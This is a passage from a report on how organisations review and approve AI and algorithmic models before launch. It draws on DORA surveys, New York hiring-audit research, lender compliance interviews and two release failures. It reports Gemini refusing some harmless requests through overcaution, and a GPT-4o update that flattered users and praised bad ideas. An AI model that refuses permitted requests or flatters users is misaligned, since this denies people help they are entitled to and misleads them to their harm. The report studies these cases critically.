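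The JRC's interviews may apply more directly to approvers. If people deciding on one loan put the company first, executives deciding on a whole model could easily do the same, and the lenders in Black and colleagues' study described this. Cowgill and colleagues' experiments on managers are closer to an approver's decision, but they could not measure harm either.

### What software engineers learned about outside approval

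Software companies have faced a similar question for decades about whether it helps to require someone outside the team to approve each change before it goes live. DORA, a research programme on software delivery now part of Google, has studied this with large surveys of people who work in software.

In its 2019 report, DORA found that organisations requiring formal approval from outside the team, such as from a senior manager or a change board, were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. Low performers release software less often, take longer to do so and recover more slowly from failures. DORA found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failed changes. It recommends review by colleagues during development, supported by automated tests.

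An outside board that signs off on changes usually knows less about each one than the people who made it, and may have only a few minutes to consider it. When that happens, the review adds delay without detecting much. Delay also encourages teams to combine many small changes into one large release, which is harder to check.

The surveys are limited because they rely on what respondents report about their own organisations and show an association, not a cause. Companies with fragile software may add approval boards because of past failures, just as risky models attract more review.

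Outside review is also more useful for catching disparities than software failures. When a change breaks a website, customers notice within minutes and engineers can reverse it, but a lender's model can refuse too many women for years without appearing broken. The team that built the model may have no access to group data, and its members gain from a quick launch. DORA's findings are therefore a better argument against having a board approve every minor update than against an independent disparity test before a model's first deployment.

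The preference for automated tests does carry over, and Upstart's tests before each model update are an example. A team could calculate approval rates by group every time it retrains a model, and ask a person to review it only when a ratio crosses an agreed limit. Reviewers would then have more time for the cases that need judgement.

### Two releases that went wrong

Public failures at AI companies can show where a review failed, if the company explains what its reviewers knew. Google and OpenAI both published explanations after withdrawing a feature or a model, but OpenAI explained much more about its decision to launch.

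#### Google's Gemini images

In February 2024 Google added a feature to its Gemini app that could create images of people. Within about three weeks, users were sharing historically implausible images, including some of Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers. Google stopped the app from generating people and began to restore the ability about six months later, with a newer image model.

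Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, said the company had tuned its image generator to show a range of people because such tools often repeat stereotypes. He said the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

The failure came largely from the attempt to correct bias. The feature would have scored well on a test of whether its pictures of doctors or footballers included different kinds of people. To detect the problem, reviewers would have needed prompts for which showing different kinds of people was a mistake. When approvers see that a disparity has disappeared, they should therefore ask what the correction does in cases it was not designed for.

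Google did not publish its test results or say whether any reviewer had objected, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers missed the problem or someone noticed it and the company launched anyway. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, promised staff better launch processes and more thorough testing, which suggests that Google thought the review had been inadequate.

#### OpenAI's flattering update

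In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. The model praised bad ideas and could reinforce users' anger or doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after completing the release. The failure did not involve bias between groups, but OpenAI's explanation is one of the most detailed accounts of a mistaken decision to release a model.

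Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and people in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, had said that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured flattery, so the testers had only their impression to weigh against the good results. OpenAI relied on those results, released the update, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

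The testers had noticed that something was wrong, though they had not identified flattery as the problem. The decision-makers did not act on this because they trusted measurements more than judgement, and one of those measurements was misleading. People tend to like flattery, so approval from users was poor evidence that the update was good for them.

A review for bias can miss harm to one group if it checks only average results. A model may improve average customer satisfaction because most customers are better off, while a caseworker reports that older people seem to be having trouble. If nobody has measured results by age, the report will look like an anecdote beside the favourable average. An approver can treat the report as a reason to measure results by age before launch.

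OpenAI changed its rules afterwards, saying it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when they are hard to measure and the other results look good. That gives the testers more authority than they had in April 2025. But a few people's impressions could now delay a good model, so the company needs a quick way to investigate their doubts.

Neither case shows how often reviews fail. Both are well known because millions of users could see the failure, whether it was a strange picture or an absurd compliment. Loan applicants would not notice a disparity in approvals this way, so the speed with which both companies reacted doesn't show how quickly a lender or a welfare agency would discover a biased model.

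### Does sign-off mainly shift the blame?

Some critics think that approval procedures protect the organisation more than the people its models affect. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. An approver could easily become one by signing a form based on a supplier's summary, with no access to the model and a launch date already set.

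In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally cannot perform the oversight expected of them. He argued that the policies therefore make a flawed algorithm look legitimate and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it.

Green mainly criticizes relying on a person to check individual decisions, and proposes more review before deployment. Agencies would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that any human oversight works. Green's argument is a strong objection to approving a model on the assumption that caseworkers will catch its errors, but it supports requiring evidence before approval.

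Some of the best evidence for the critics comes from New York's audits. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that used its audit to claim that its "candidate screening features are not influenced by any biases". The public version of that audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor marked tools as having "passed", including some for which the vast majority of applicants had no demographic data. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

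Another difficulty is that the law imposes duties on employers, although most of them rent their tools from vendors, as Wright and colleagues point out. If an audit shows a disparity, the employer takes the blame, but only the vendor can correct the model.

Defenders of sign-off reply that, besides assigning blame, it creates records, discourages people from proposing weak models, and gives advisers leverage over executives. The evidence for these benefits is uneven.

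#### Records

Even poor records are useful to outsiders. Gerchick and colleagues could show that the audits were inadequate only because employers had published them. The Comptroller's staff needed documents to find the 17 potential problems, and DWP's critics could dispute its ratios because it had published them.

But an organisation has a reason not to create a record that could hurt it. Employers in New York could avoid an embarrassing public record by deciding that the law did not cover their tool, or by paying for an audit and not publishing it. Some employers and auditors replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the earlier results. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the regulator, which would keep all of them in one public place. Inside a company, a similar rule would require staff to file every test result with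 the review team, including results for models that never launched.

#### Deterrence

A review may prevent harm even if reviewers never reject a model, if developers drop weak proposals because they expect awkward questions. This is plausible, but dropped proposals are almost never recorded. The company that stopped using automated tools for New York jobs is one of the few documented examples, and nobody knows whether its tools were biased. A burdensome review could discourage developers from proposing good models as easily as bad ones.

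An organisation could look for deterrence by comparing how many models its teams proposed before and after it introduced reviews. Suppose the number fell from 40 a year to 30. The review is probably helping if most of the ten missing models had poor data or unclear benefits, but not if they were dropped because small teams lacked the budget for the paperwork. To find out, the organisation has to ask the teams what they abandoned and why.

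#### Leverage

The evidence is strongest that legal risk gives a lender's compliance advisers leverage. Every interviewee at a lender covered by fair lending law described a dedicated compliance unit to Black and colleagues, while earlier research found that companies outside the law do not always have one. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review". Settlements at other lenders and the prospect of an examination also strengthened the advisers' case.

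However, most of that leverage came from the regulator. A form that nobody outside the company will read gives a fairness adviser much less to bargain with. Black and colleagues also cite earlier studies of discrimination and privacy law in which companies used their freedom to interpret a rule to make a show of complying without really changing. Some lenders do this when they write justification memos instead of searching for a fairer model.

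The critics are right about reviews that cannot change anything, and New York's law shows how easily a legislature can create one. They are less convincing about a committee such as UW Health's, which refused a model, or about lenders whose advisers expect an examiner to read their work. Reviews that can change something should sometimes lead to decisions against the organisation's immediate interests, such as delaying a launch, rejecting a supplier or choosing a model that earns less than the baseline. If a programme has completed hundreds of reviews with no such decision on record, it probably exists to protect the organisation.

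Approvers can protect themselves from unfair blame, and make the review more useful, by recording what they could not check and what result would prove them wrong. A lender's executive might write that the supplier refused access to its training data, and that the lender will suspend the model if the AIR for any group falls below 0.85 in the first six months. Someone can then compare the prediction with what happened. Few organisations publish such records, which is one reason so little is known about whether their reviews reduce harm.
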